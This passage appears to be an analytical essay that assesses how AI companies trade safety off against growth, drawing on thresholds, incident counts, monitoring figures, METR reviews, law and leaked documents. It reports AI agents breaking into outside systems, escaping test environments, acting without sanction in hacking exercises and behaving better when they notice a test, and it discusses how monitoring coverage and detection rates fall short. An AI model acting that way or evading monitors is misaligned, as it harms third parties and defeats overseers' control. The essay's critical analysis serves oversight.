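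OpenAI's cost is harder to estimate. Its revenue stalled in the months after it held back GPT-6.1, but reportedly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. OpenAI may also have recovered some of the cost by using the idle training chips to serve customers. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

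By the costly-signal test, the August and September pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI puts safety first, because its systems had just broken into another company and then escaped again, and a company that cared only about growth would also have wanted to stop such incidents. The continued hold on its largest training run is stronger evidence, because OpenAI kept it in place after resuming other work. The GPT-6.1 and Anthropic delays are even stronger evidence, since no public accident involving those models had forced the decision. But both companies were asking for industry-wide restraint at the time, and a voluntary delay makes that request more credible.

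A delay also barely shows in the release calendar. If Anthropic's six-week delay runs from the announcement, its next model could come out around 11 January 2027, 63 days after Mythos 5.2. Its average gap between releases in 2025 was 68 days. Outsiders don't know when either company had planned to launch, so they can't tell how much of an announced delay is real. A company that delayed a model for commercial reasons would have an obvious motive to cite safety.

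### The missing records

The Financial Times report is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's testers had less time in 2025 than in 2023. It is weaker evidence that they did less testing, because both claims came from the same eight people and OpenAI disputed the second. There is no comparable report on how long testers had in 2026. The record of pauses shows that executives will delay a release when a model poses a risk of hacking other people's systems. It contains no example of a company delaying a model because of a slower or less visible harm, such as emotional dependence, which is the kind a week of testing is most likely to miss.

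Companies must already have most of the records that would settle this question, including the date testers received the final version of a model, the hours and computing power they spent testing it, and any problems they found too late to fix. Companies could publish the date in every system card with almost no effort. A company could still make the testing period look longer than it was by handing over a model early and changing it afterwards, so the card would also have to list any changes made after that date.

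## Which safety measures do AI company leaders track?

AI companies rarely publish how much time their testers had, but they publish a good deal about what they test for and how they monitor their models. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic now receive test scores, incident reports, monitoring figures and long written arguments about risk. Some of these can stop a release, but the companies state no consequence for others.

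### Tests against thresholds

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI defines three tiers of dangerous abilities each for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down). For weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it could meaningfully help a novice, and the third if it could help an expert make a highly dangerous new weapon.

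Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores should raise an alarm. A low score can rule out a danger, but a high one only prompts a closer look, for example by human experts. The company calls the final decision a "holistic judgment". Under its April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, Altman or someone he designates decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision.

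OpenAI does not release a model if too much risk remains after it has added safeguards. In its 2025 framework, it also promised to "halt further development" of models at the highest level, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, July 2026). But OpenAI sets the standard for those safeguards itself, and it now sells GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical for hacking. A threshold like this makes a company do more work before it continues development, but doesn't limit how capable its models become.

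Some harms have no threshold. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns and election interference, as a risk, but it has set no threshold for it and prefers to monitor for it after release. Emotional dependence on a chatbot doesn't obviously fit OpenAI's definition.

A team's incentive to test also depends on what the company does when results are inconclusive. If the company adds safeguards only when a test shows danger, a team that tests less will find fewer crossed thresholds. If it adds them unless tests rule danger out, the team has a reason to test properly, because testing less brings the extra work sooner. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes taken the second approach "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for weapons.

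### Rates of bad behaviour

System cards report how often a model misbehaves in tests, as in OpenAI's figures for flattery before and after GPT-5. Outside testers also measure this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise 43 times, and in nine runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). That is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. The institute had also left internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off, so the rate doesn't apply to customers' use of the model.

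A poor rate can delay a launch, as GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour did. OpenAI hasn't published the threshold the model missed, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

A measured failure rate of zero doesn't rule out many failures in use. When a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). No failures in 1,000 questions is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation of that type a week, a 0.3% rate would mean 3.6 million failures a week.

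### Incident counts

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how Anthropic counted incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three such incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed that the scan had missed some tests with internet access, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged in a first pass and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

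The count rose from three to four because the company searched more thoroughly, not because any model's behavior had changed. The wide search is good evidence that few such incidents remain undiscovered in those records, although a model did the reviewing.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, according to a summary in EconoTimes. Anthropic's count of 4 includes only unauthorised access to other people's systems, and the OpenAI figure comes from an opponent in court, so the two numbers are not a fair basis for ranking the companies.

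Companies also make mistakes that no incident count would include. Anthropic disclosed several in its August Risk Report, though it could easily have left most of them out. Mowshowitz lists them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders, which may teach a model to hide its thinking. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources.

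### Monitoring coverage and response time

Coverage is the share of a model's activity that a monitor checks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* relays that OpenAI monitors "most" internal and external uses, all internal uses that involve tools, and everything its frontier research models do. The share of bad actions that a company catches depends on a second number as well:

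share caught = coverage × detection rate

OpenAI published how much activity its monitoring covers, but readers have more need of the detection rate, the share of bad actions a monitor recognises among those it sees. Suppose a monitor covers 95% of activity and has a detection rate of 70%, so it catches about 67% of bad actions. Extending coverage to all activity would raise that to 70%, while improving the detection rate to 90% would raise it to 86%. Poor detection can also go unnoticed. A gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests, lasted eleven months before the company found it and marked down its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks (rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)).

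OpenAI's best-known response time is 35 seconds, the longest its Control Room system should take to stop a research model's output after someone, or something, orders a halt. The system also stops output if it becomes unavailable itself, which is how a good emergency brake works. But the total time an agent runs loose is

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt

and the 35 seconds covers only the last part. In September an agent was online for two and a half hours, and 35 seconds is 0.4% of that. OpenAI has since shortened the other parts for one kind of failure, because the system now pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. For failures that a network filter can't see, such as an agent quietly sabotaging code, noticing is still likely to take the longest, and OpenAI gives no figure for it.

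### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that something is safe enough, like those regulators ask for in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for the documents it wants developers to write before training continues, and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use and again before public release, so the document could be used to block either move.

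Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its *Risk Report* (2026), which goes to its board and to outside reviewers. The report's argument on misalignment consists of eight claims, most of which give a probability in words. One is that severe, undetected misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Another is that if it did exist, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

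Two fair readings of words like these could differ by a factor of ten. One reader might take them to mean a 5% chance that such a flaw exists and a 60% chance that the safeguards would hold, which leaves a 2% chance that the flaw exists and the safeguards fail. Another might take them to mean 1% and 80%, which leaves 0.2%. Neither result is the chance of a catastrophe, since the model would also have to be able to cause one. Because the second claim is worded more weakly, the conclusion depends mostly on the first. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which is an easy way to find errors but doesn't do much to establish whether Claude is trustworthy.

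### Safety measures beside growth targets

| Measure | Number | Date | Named owner | Published | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue target | A little over $60 billion run rate | Late 2026 | None reported | Leaked | Nothing written; a memo putting revenue first followed |
| ChatGPT daily users | Up 5% | End of 2025 | Turley | Leaked | Unknown |
| Llama 4 "to lead" on benchmarks | None | 2025 | Al-Dahle's unit | Told to investors | The unit lost its standing |
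| OpenAI capability thresholds | Tiers described in words | Each release | Altman or his designee decides | Yes | No release without safeguards; at Critical, a halt to development |
| Anthropic threshold for automated research | Progress twice as fast | None | Board and trust, in some cases | Yes | A delay, depending on rivals |
| Rates of bad behaviour | Yes | Each release | None public | Yes | Can block a launch, but the pass mark is secret |
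| Incident counts | Yes, with no limit | None | None public | In part | A report to the authorities, if serious |
| Monitoring coverage | Mostly "most" or "all" | None | None public | In part | Unknown |
| Time to halt a job | 35 seconds | None | None public | Yes | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Verdicts in words | Every three to six months | Board receives them | Yes, with redactions | Can support a pause |

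On paper, safety looks better than one might expect. Thresholds are the only measures in the table for which a company has published what it must do, and unlike revenue targets, they can halt work. But growth targets give managers what they need from day to day: a number, a deadline and often someone to follow up. Microsoft came closest to combining these strengths when it made security a factor in its executives' pay.

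### Limits and targets

Some of the difference comes from what the measures are for. A company tries to raise its revenue R as far as it can while keeping risk K below a limit L:

make R as large as possible, subject to K ≤ L

Every extra dollar counts towards the first part. The second part doesn't change as long as the risk K stays below the limit L, so a team that halves the risk of a model already under the limit has no result to report. The limit matters only as the company approaches it, which tends to happen just before a launch, when the company least wants to be constrained.

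This doesn't make a limit weaker, because a real limit rules some options out however profitable they are, whereas a firm can trade one target off against another. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought employers should use this kind of rule when they can't measure a worker's effort. But a limit doesn't give leaders a weekly number to ask their staff about.

Success at safety is also hard to measure, because a company that takes large risks can go years without a disaster, like the more dangerous refinery in the earlier example. A 5% difference in daily users is obvious within days. Leaders can still track the condition of their defences, as BP should have done instead of relying on injury rates. Coverage and halting time are measures of this type, which probably makes them the most promising numbers in the table, but they are also the ones with no stated owner or consequence.

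### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can also report a safety gain that is only a side effect of making its models more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues tested dozens of models on ordinary capability benchmarks and combined each model's results into a single score for general ability. They found that about half of the safety benchmarks they checked closely tracked that score. Models did better on tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge mostly because they knew more. Tests of bias did not follow this pattern, and more capable models looked more dangerous on tests of knowledge that could help make weapons.

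As a remedy, they suggest looking for safety progress that capability doesn't explain. Suppose that across the industry, a safety score rises by 3 points for every 10 points of general ability, and a new model is 20 points more able and 7 points safer. Six of the seven points would have come anyway, so the safety team can take credit for one. No developer in the table reports its results this way.

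These were models from 2024 or earlier, and in 2026 two further problems matter more. First, according to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model could automate research have saturated, meaning that models now score so highly that the tests can't separate a model below the threshold from one well above it. Second, a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better because of it. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its Risk Report that this may be more common than it believes. A more capable model should be better at noticing tests, so its behaviour scores could improve while its behaviour outside tests did not.

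### METR's reviews

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's Risk Reports in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) then examined the August report's argument about misalignment. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

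That is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees". If risk is low because models are limited, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve, and Anthropic was releasing a leading model about every 50 days. The review was also fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

Anthropic has since loosened its terms. From 15 October it gave six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and it cannot veto what they publish about risk, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The scheme's protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts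 of interest and cooling-off periods.

### How fast is Anthropic's research going?

METR's largest piece of work concerned how much AI speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is crossed roughly when AI doubles the pace of that progress. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

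The calculation divides the current rate of progress by an earlier one. If models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20, progress is twice as fast. The hard part is choosing the index and the earlier period. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when other companies' models were included.

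The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful, since the uncertainty is dozens of times larger. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If the sources of extra speed add together, AI alone would have taken Anthropic to about 1.8 times its old pace. News coverage left out most of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without the restriction to well-defined tasks in its summary.

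METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on the redacted evidence. This is better than a veto, but readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

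In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall pace as well as on models it had yet to build.

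Declaring a threshold met in advance is the cautious choice, and it let Anthropic avoid arguing over whether 1.97 should count as below 2. It has had little visible effect so far. The only delay Anthropic has announced since then, on 30 November, was about hacking, and the promise attached to this threshold depends on what rivals do.

Anthropic has told investors that it must raise the quantity this threshold limits to keep up with its rivals. In October, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, drew attention to the company's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Amodei replied that this was ordinary business and that he could list many safety measures that had cost the company money. Both can be true. But a research manager who sees 26% rise to 40% will report it as an achievement,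 while a safety reviewer should treat it as a warning, and it is unclear whose view would prevail.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a post by Altman, Brockman and the company that calls for the industry to agree on capability limits and for companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each one. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as one way to judge when a model reaches a limit, and it has published how its own scores changed over time. Prediction error falls fairly smoothly with compute, so developers might be able to predict months ahead when a model will reach a limit. OpenAI left open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the check.

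### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (TensorFeed). These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

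They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so a company that searched its records as lightly as Anthropic first did would have fewer incidents to report. Most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an agent breaking into another company without hurting anyone may not count.

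The law lets companies choose their own thresholds. It does not cover executive pay or staff incentives, but it protects employees who report dangers and requires the largest developers to pass internal reports to their directors every quarter. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

The EU's Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for more. It is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The safety chapter requires companies to set measurable risk tiers and use them to decide whether to proceed. It also calls for estimates of when a model will pass the next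 tier, which would supply the date missing from most of the safety rows in the table. Companies must assign responsibility for each major risk within the organisation and give those people enough staff, money and computing power.

Of the two, only the Code mentions incentives. It suggests that one sign of a healthy risk culture is incentives that discourage staff who assess and reduce risks from taking excessive ones. This is an example of good practice rather than a rule on bonuses, and a company could satisfy it while paying its chief executive entirely in shares.

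OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a document to meet these laws, in addition to their own safety policies. Calvin complained that Anthropic's legal document is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use, and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI also has some flexibility, because although it must consider every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. At one release every 56 days, OpenAI would meet that condition on about half the days of the year.

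## How much can outsiders learn from earnings calls, filings and leaked memos?

The new laws require AI companies to publish parts of their risk assessments, but not their internal targets. Outsiders have to piece those targets together from documents written for other purposes. How much they can trust a document depends on its intended readers and the consequences of making a false statement in it.

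### What a false statement costs

US law is strictest about prospectuses. Investors who lose money can sue over a materially false statement in one without proving that the company meant to mislead them, and directors, auditors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too. If the false statement came on an earnings call, investors must show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless. Forecasts have extra protection as long as the company warns that it may miss them, so Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), like most such calls, opens with a notice that results "could differ materially". That protection doesn't cover a company's first public sale of shares, which may be why Anthropic gave no forecast in its prospectus, although it had given private investors several.

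Executives risk much less with informal statements than with formal ones. In August 2018 Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in 2023 a jury found him not liable to shareholders.

The table runs roughly from the most costly source to falsify to the least.

| Source | Written for | What a false statement risks | Usual bias |
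|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus and audited accounts | Investors and regulators | Lawsuits without proof of intent | Lists every risk; omits what is too small to affect investors |
| Proxy statement | Shareholders | Lawsuits and regulators' penalties | Justifies pay after the board has decided it |
| Court testimony and exhibits | The court; for old emails, whoever first received them | Perjury charges for testimony; little for an old email | Each side's lawyers choose what to show |
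| Earnings call | Investors and analysts | Lawsuits if knowing or reckless | Good news about money |
| Private investor deck | Possible funders | Fraud claims, seldom in public | Sells growth |
| Leaked memo | Staff | The staff's trust | The leaker chooses which memo, and when |
| Interview | The public | Embarrassment | The speaker's best account of himself |

The sources most likely to be accurate may contain nothing about a company's priorities. OpenAI's revenue and user targets, for instance, became public through leaks.

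A long list of risks in a prospectus is poor evidence that a company is worried, since a company that has warned about a danger is harder to sue when it happens. The lists do contain some information, as Campbell and colleagues (2014) found that US companies facing greater risks wrote more about them. But Anthropic mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly, as Mowshowitz complained, and its lawyers might well have written much the same paragraph whether or not the company was worried.

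Filings also leave out anything too small to matter to a reasonable investor. If Anthropic cut its safety research by $100 million a year, it would save about 0.1% of its run-rate revenue. Investors might never hear about the cut, though it could be a large part of the safety budget.

Suppliers' filings can fill some gaps. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings that named Anthropic from January to early July 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. The chip company Broadcom told the SEC that it had guaranteed $29 billion of debt for "a customer", but its press release named Anthropic. Regulators can also ask about omissions, as when SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its compute contract with Anthropic. These disclosures help outsiders learn about compute and money, but suppliers don't have to report how thoroughly their customers test models.

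Leaks can come from people with opposite interests. In the article about OpenAI's missed revenue target, Forlini also relays a report that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. A "source familiar with OpenAI's finances" then told her that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for nearly three years at that rate. Both figures may be true, but the first makes OpenAI look weak and the second makes it look safe, at a time when it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

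### Counting what executives talk about

Researchers have tried for decades to measure leaders' priorities from text, usually starting from William Ocasio's 1997 paper *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*. Ocasio argued that what a company does depends on which issues its decision-makers attend to, and that their attention depends on situations such as meetings and reports and on how the company's rules and resources distribute issues among people. Schein had made a related claim, but about what leaders teach their staff.

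Researchers can't observe executives' attention directly, so they estimate it by counting words in what executives write. Eggers and Kaplan (2009) used chief executives' annual letters to shareholders to study how quickly communications companies entered the fibre optics market. Companies entered sooner when their chief executives wrote more about the new technology, and later when they wrote more about existing technologies. Yadav, Prabhu and Chandy (2007) found that banks whose chief executives wrote more about the future and the outside world were faster to develop and introduce internet banking. Chief executives can also write about decisions their companies have already made, so these word counts may predict actions without showing that attention caused them.

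Counts of stated values have a worse record. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) found that large US companies' performance was unrelated to the values they advertised on their websites, but was related to how employees viewed their managers' integrity. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that companies whose chief executives signed a 2019 pledge to serve all their stakeholders broke environmental and labour rules more often than their peers. Almost any company gains by sounding responsible, whereas a chief executive gains little by pretending to be interested in fibre optics. Word counts should therefore predict an AI company's next product better than they predict its conduct on safety.

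Words also change meaning depending on context. Loughran and McDonald (2011) found that almost three-quarters of the words a widely used dictionary classed as negative, such as "liability" and "tax", are not usually negative in financial reports.

### One earnings call, counted

Alphabet's results for the second quarter of 2026 show how such a count works. Pichai's opening remarks, in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), are short enough to count by hand. Every sentence or bullet point that gives an amount, a percentage or a multiple is counted and classed by what the number measures. There are four classes: revenue, including signed orders; use, meaning users, customers and how much they use or buy; compute, meaning chips and data centres; and safety, meaning harm from AI and steps to prevent it.

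| Subject | Statements with a number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 24 | 950 million people use the Gemini app each month |
| Revenue | 5 | Cloud revenue grew by 82% |
| Compute | 2 | A new processor gives 30% better performance per dollar |
| Safety | 0 | None |
| Other | 2 | A drug-design subsidiary raised over $2 billion |

Some of these choices are debatable. Four of the statements about use count tokens, and classifying them as compute instead would raise that category from two statements to six. Three more concern security products that Google sells, and a generous reader could count those as statements about safety. A search for words beginning with "safe" would find one, in a sentence about drones that had "safely completed" more than a million deliveries. The rule also misses Pichai's most informative remark on compute, that Google was still "supply constrained", because the remark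 includes no number.

The count of zero statements about safety is consistent with a chief executive who ignores safety, but also with one who discusses it every morning, just not with shareholders. People listen to earnings calls to estimate future profits, and Pichai was giving them information for that purpose. The 24 statements about use are better evidence, because they show which numbers Google collects and considers impressive.

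On 12 November 2026 Alphabet (2026) held a call for investors, separate from its earnings calls, on AI responsibility and energy. The first half was almost entirely about safety. One investor had asked in advance who could delay a product over a safety objection and how often that happened. David Bledin, a vice-president responsible for the subject, replied that product owners are accountable for both the commercial success and the risks of what they launch. If a severe risk remains, a committee of senior executives decides. He said that outright delays from unresolved disputes were "pretty rare" because teams schedule time for safety fixes.

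Investors can learn more from Bledin's answer than from a word count. Product owners have one duty that is easy to measure and one that is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about this arrangement, although the committee limits the damage. But delays could be rare because reviewers settle their objections early or because they seldom win. Bledin didn't say how many launches had changed after an objection, and nobody could ask a follow-up because an Alphabet employee was reading out the questions.

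Calls can also reveal how executives think their business works. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg promised strong privacy and security in AI agents but didn't discuss the dangers of more capable models. Li, the chief financial officer, said revenue depended on how engaging Meta's services are and how well the company earns money from that engagement, then reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage. Investors build forecasts on statements like hers, so she would have little reason to name the wrong factors. Her statement is good evidence that engagement matters to Meta's executives, though it doesn't show what they would give up for it.

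### The leaked OpenAI accounts

In June 2026 the writer Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. The numbers are a strong source because auditors had checked them, but the leak is a weak one because the person who decided to release them is unknown.

Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the article in Zitron's newsletter, put the most dramatic comparison in its title. The other lines look different:

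| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.07 | 3.5 times |
| Costs and expenses | 12.4 | 34.0 | 2.7 times |
| Operating loss | 8.7 | 20.92 | 2.4 times |
| Net loss attributable to the company | 5.09 | 38.5 | 7.6 times |

OpenAI's operating loss, the amount it lost by running its business, grew more slowly than its revenue. Its net loss grew much faster because of charges that Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, links to the company's conversion from a non-profit. Cape Fear Advisors gives a total net loss of $60.4 billion, which probably includes the part that falls on other owners. It attributes the roughly $40 billion gap between this total and the operating loss to changes in the value of investors' claims. Those claims can grow when a company becomes more valuable, and the accounts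 record that growth as a loss. Mowshowitz explains Anthropic's reported loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 in the same way. Zitron's headline was accurate, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a measure of reckless spending.

The accounts also make it possible to check something OpenAI had said about itself. Friar's figures for annualised revenue were $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025. Gizmodo contrasted the $20 billion with the $13.07 billion in the accounts and suggested "funky business math". If revenue grows at a constant percentage rate, the total for the year should be

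(run rate at the end − run rate at the start) / ln(end ÷ start)

For 2024, that gives (6 − 2)/ln 3, or about $3.6 billion, and the accounts show $3.7 billion. For 2025, it gives about $11.6 billion, while growth by the same dollar amount each month would give $13 billion. The audited figures support Friar's, as long as hers described the end of each year. This gives outsiders somewhat more reason to trust OpenAI's published run rates, though not necessarily the leaked ones.

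The accounts are less useful for judging priorities. Tolomia reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, more than three times the $5.73 billion it spent on sales and marketing, but none of the reported lines separates safety research from the work of building stronger models. The accounts do show whom OpenAI depends on. Close to half of its costs went to Microsoft, and two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, together supplied about 9% of its revenue.

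### Diaries and depositions

Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later sued, accusing its leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. The case went to trial in California in the spring of 2026. By then, both sides had made public years of private emails, notes and testimony, most of which would not have appeared in company filings.

The most quoted document is Brockman's diary. In 2017, while the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company, he wrote about committing to the non-profit: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote these lines privately, not for investors, so they are more candid than anything on an earnings call. But people also write down thoughts that they later reject. Musk's lawyers chose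 these lines, and OpenAI responded by publishing longer extracts, arguing that Brockman had been weighing Musk's demands for control.

The diary is weak evidence of why Brockman's 2026 memo made revenue OpenAI's "north star". The two were written nine years apart, and a person can want to be rich and also think that his company needs revenue to carry out its mission. Brockman's testimony that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion is more solid evidence of his financial interest. Until then, outsiders had no official record of how much he stood to gain.

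How far testimony can be trusted depends on what the witness knows. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023, accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying". In his deposition, Sutskever said that much of the material had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Someone who had seen only a leaked copy of the memo would have thought it much stronger evidence than Sutskever did.

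Murati's own testimony bears more directly on priorities. She said Altman falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board. If her account is right, and Altman had not simply misunderstood the lawyers, the chief executive tried to get a model past a safety check, which no published metric would have revealed. This is only one person's account, although she gave it under oath and had little to gain by inventing it.

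Musk and OpenAI both used documents selectively in their legal dispute. In 2024 OpenAI published a 2018 email in which Musk said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", which undercut his complaint about its pursuit of money. Court records are therefore best for establishing that a particular person wrote or said something. They are poor evidence of how often such things happened, because neither side was looking for documents that showed routine behavior.

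### Grades from outside

Independent ratings could save readers much of this work. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C (2.28 and 2.01), Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

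None of the 37 indicators has a title that mentions pay, bonuses or growth targets, so a company that pays its executives entirely for growth may not lose marks for it. The closest indicators cover risk governance, company structure and whistleblowing. The institute also sent companies a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. These policies affect incentives because staff are more likely to report a problem if they won't lose their jobs for it.

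The index does compare words with conduct, and it found that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. It also criticised Google DeepMind because it was unclear which body there could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Bledin's answer four months later suggests that this criticism was fair, because the body he named for such decisions consists of senior executives.

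Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the 2026 survey, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The five that answered received the five highest scores. Companies that disclose more may be safer, but answering also gives graders evidence, and companies earn credit on one indicator for taking part. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, so that indicator alone could have decided which of them ranked higher.

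The previous edition found the companies "far short of emerging global standards", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would keep innovating on safety as its models advanced. xAI's reply, apparently automatic, was "Legacy Media Lies". OpenAI has since slipped from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, so low grades have not obviously pushed companies to improve. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on developers weakening their commitments.

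The institute's own views also affect the grades. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A developer that opposes such a ban loses credit for a policy disagreement, however careful its testing. The experts also chose their own weights and their individual grades are secret, so a small gap, such as the one between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, may mean little. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is much too large to explain that way.

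### Could metrics reveal nothing about priorities?

A sceptic could grant that every figure is accurate and still deny that anyone can read priorities from it. What people do depends on what they believe as well as on what they want. Suppose a leader releases a model when

B > p × w × H

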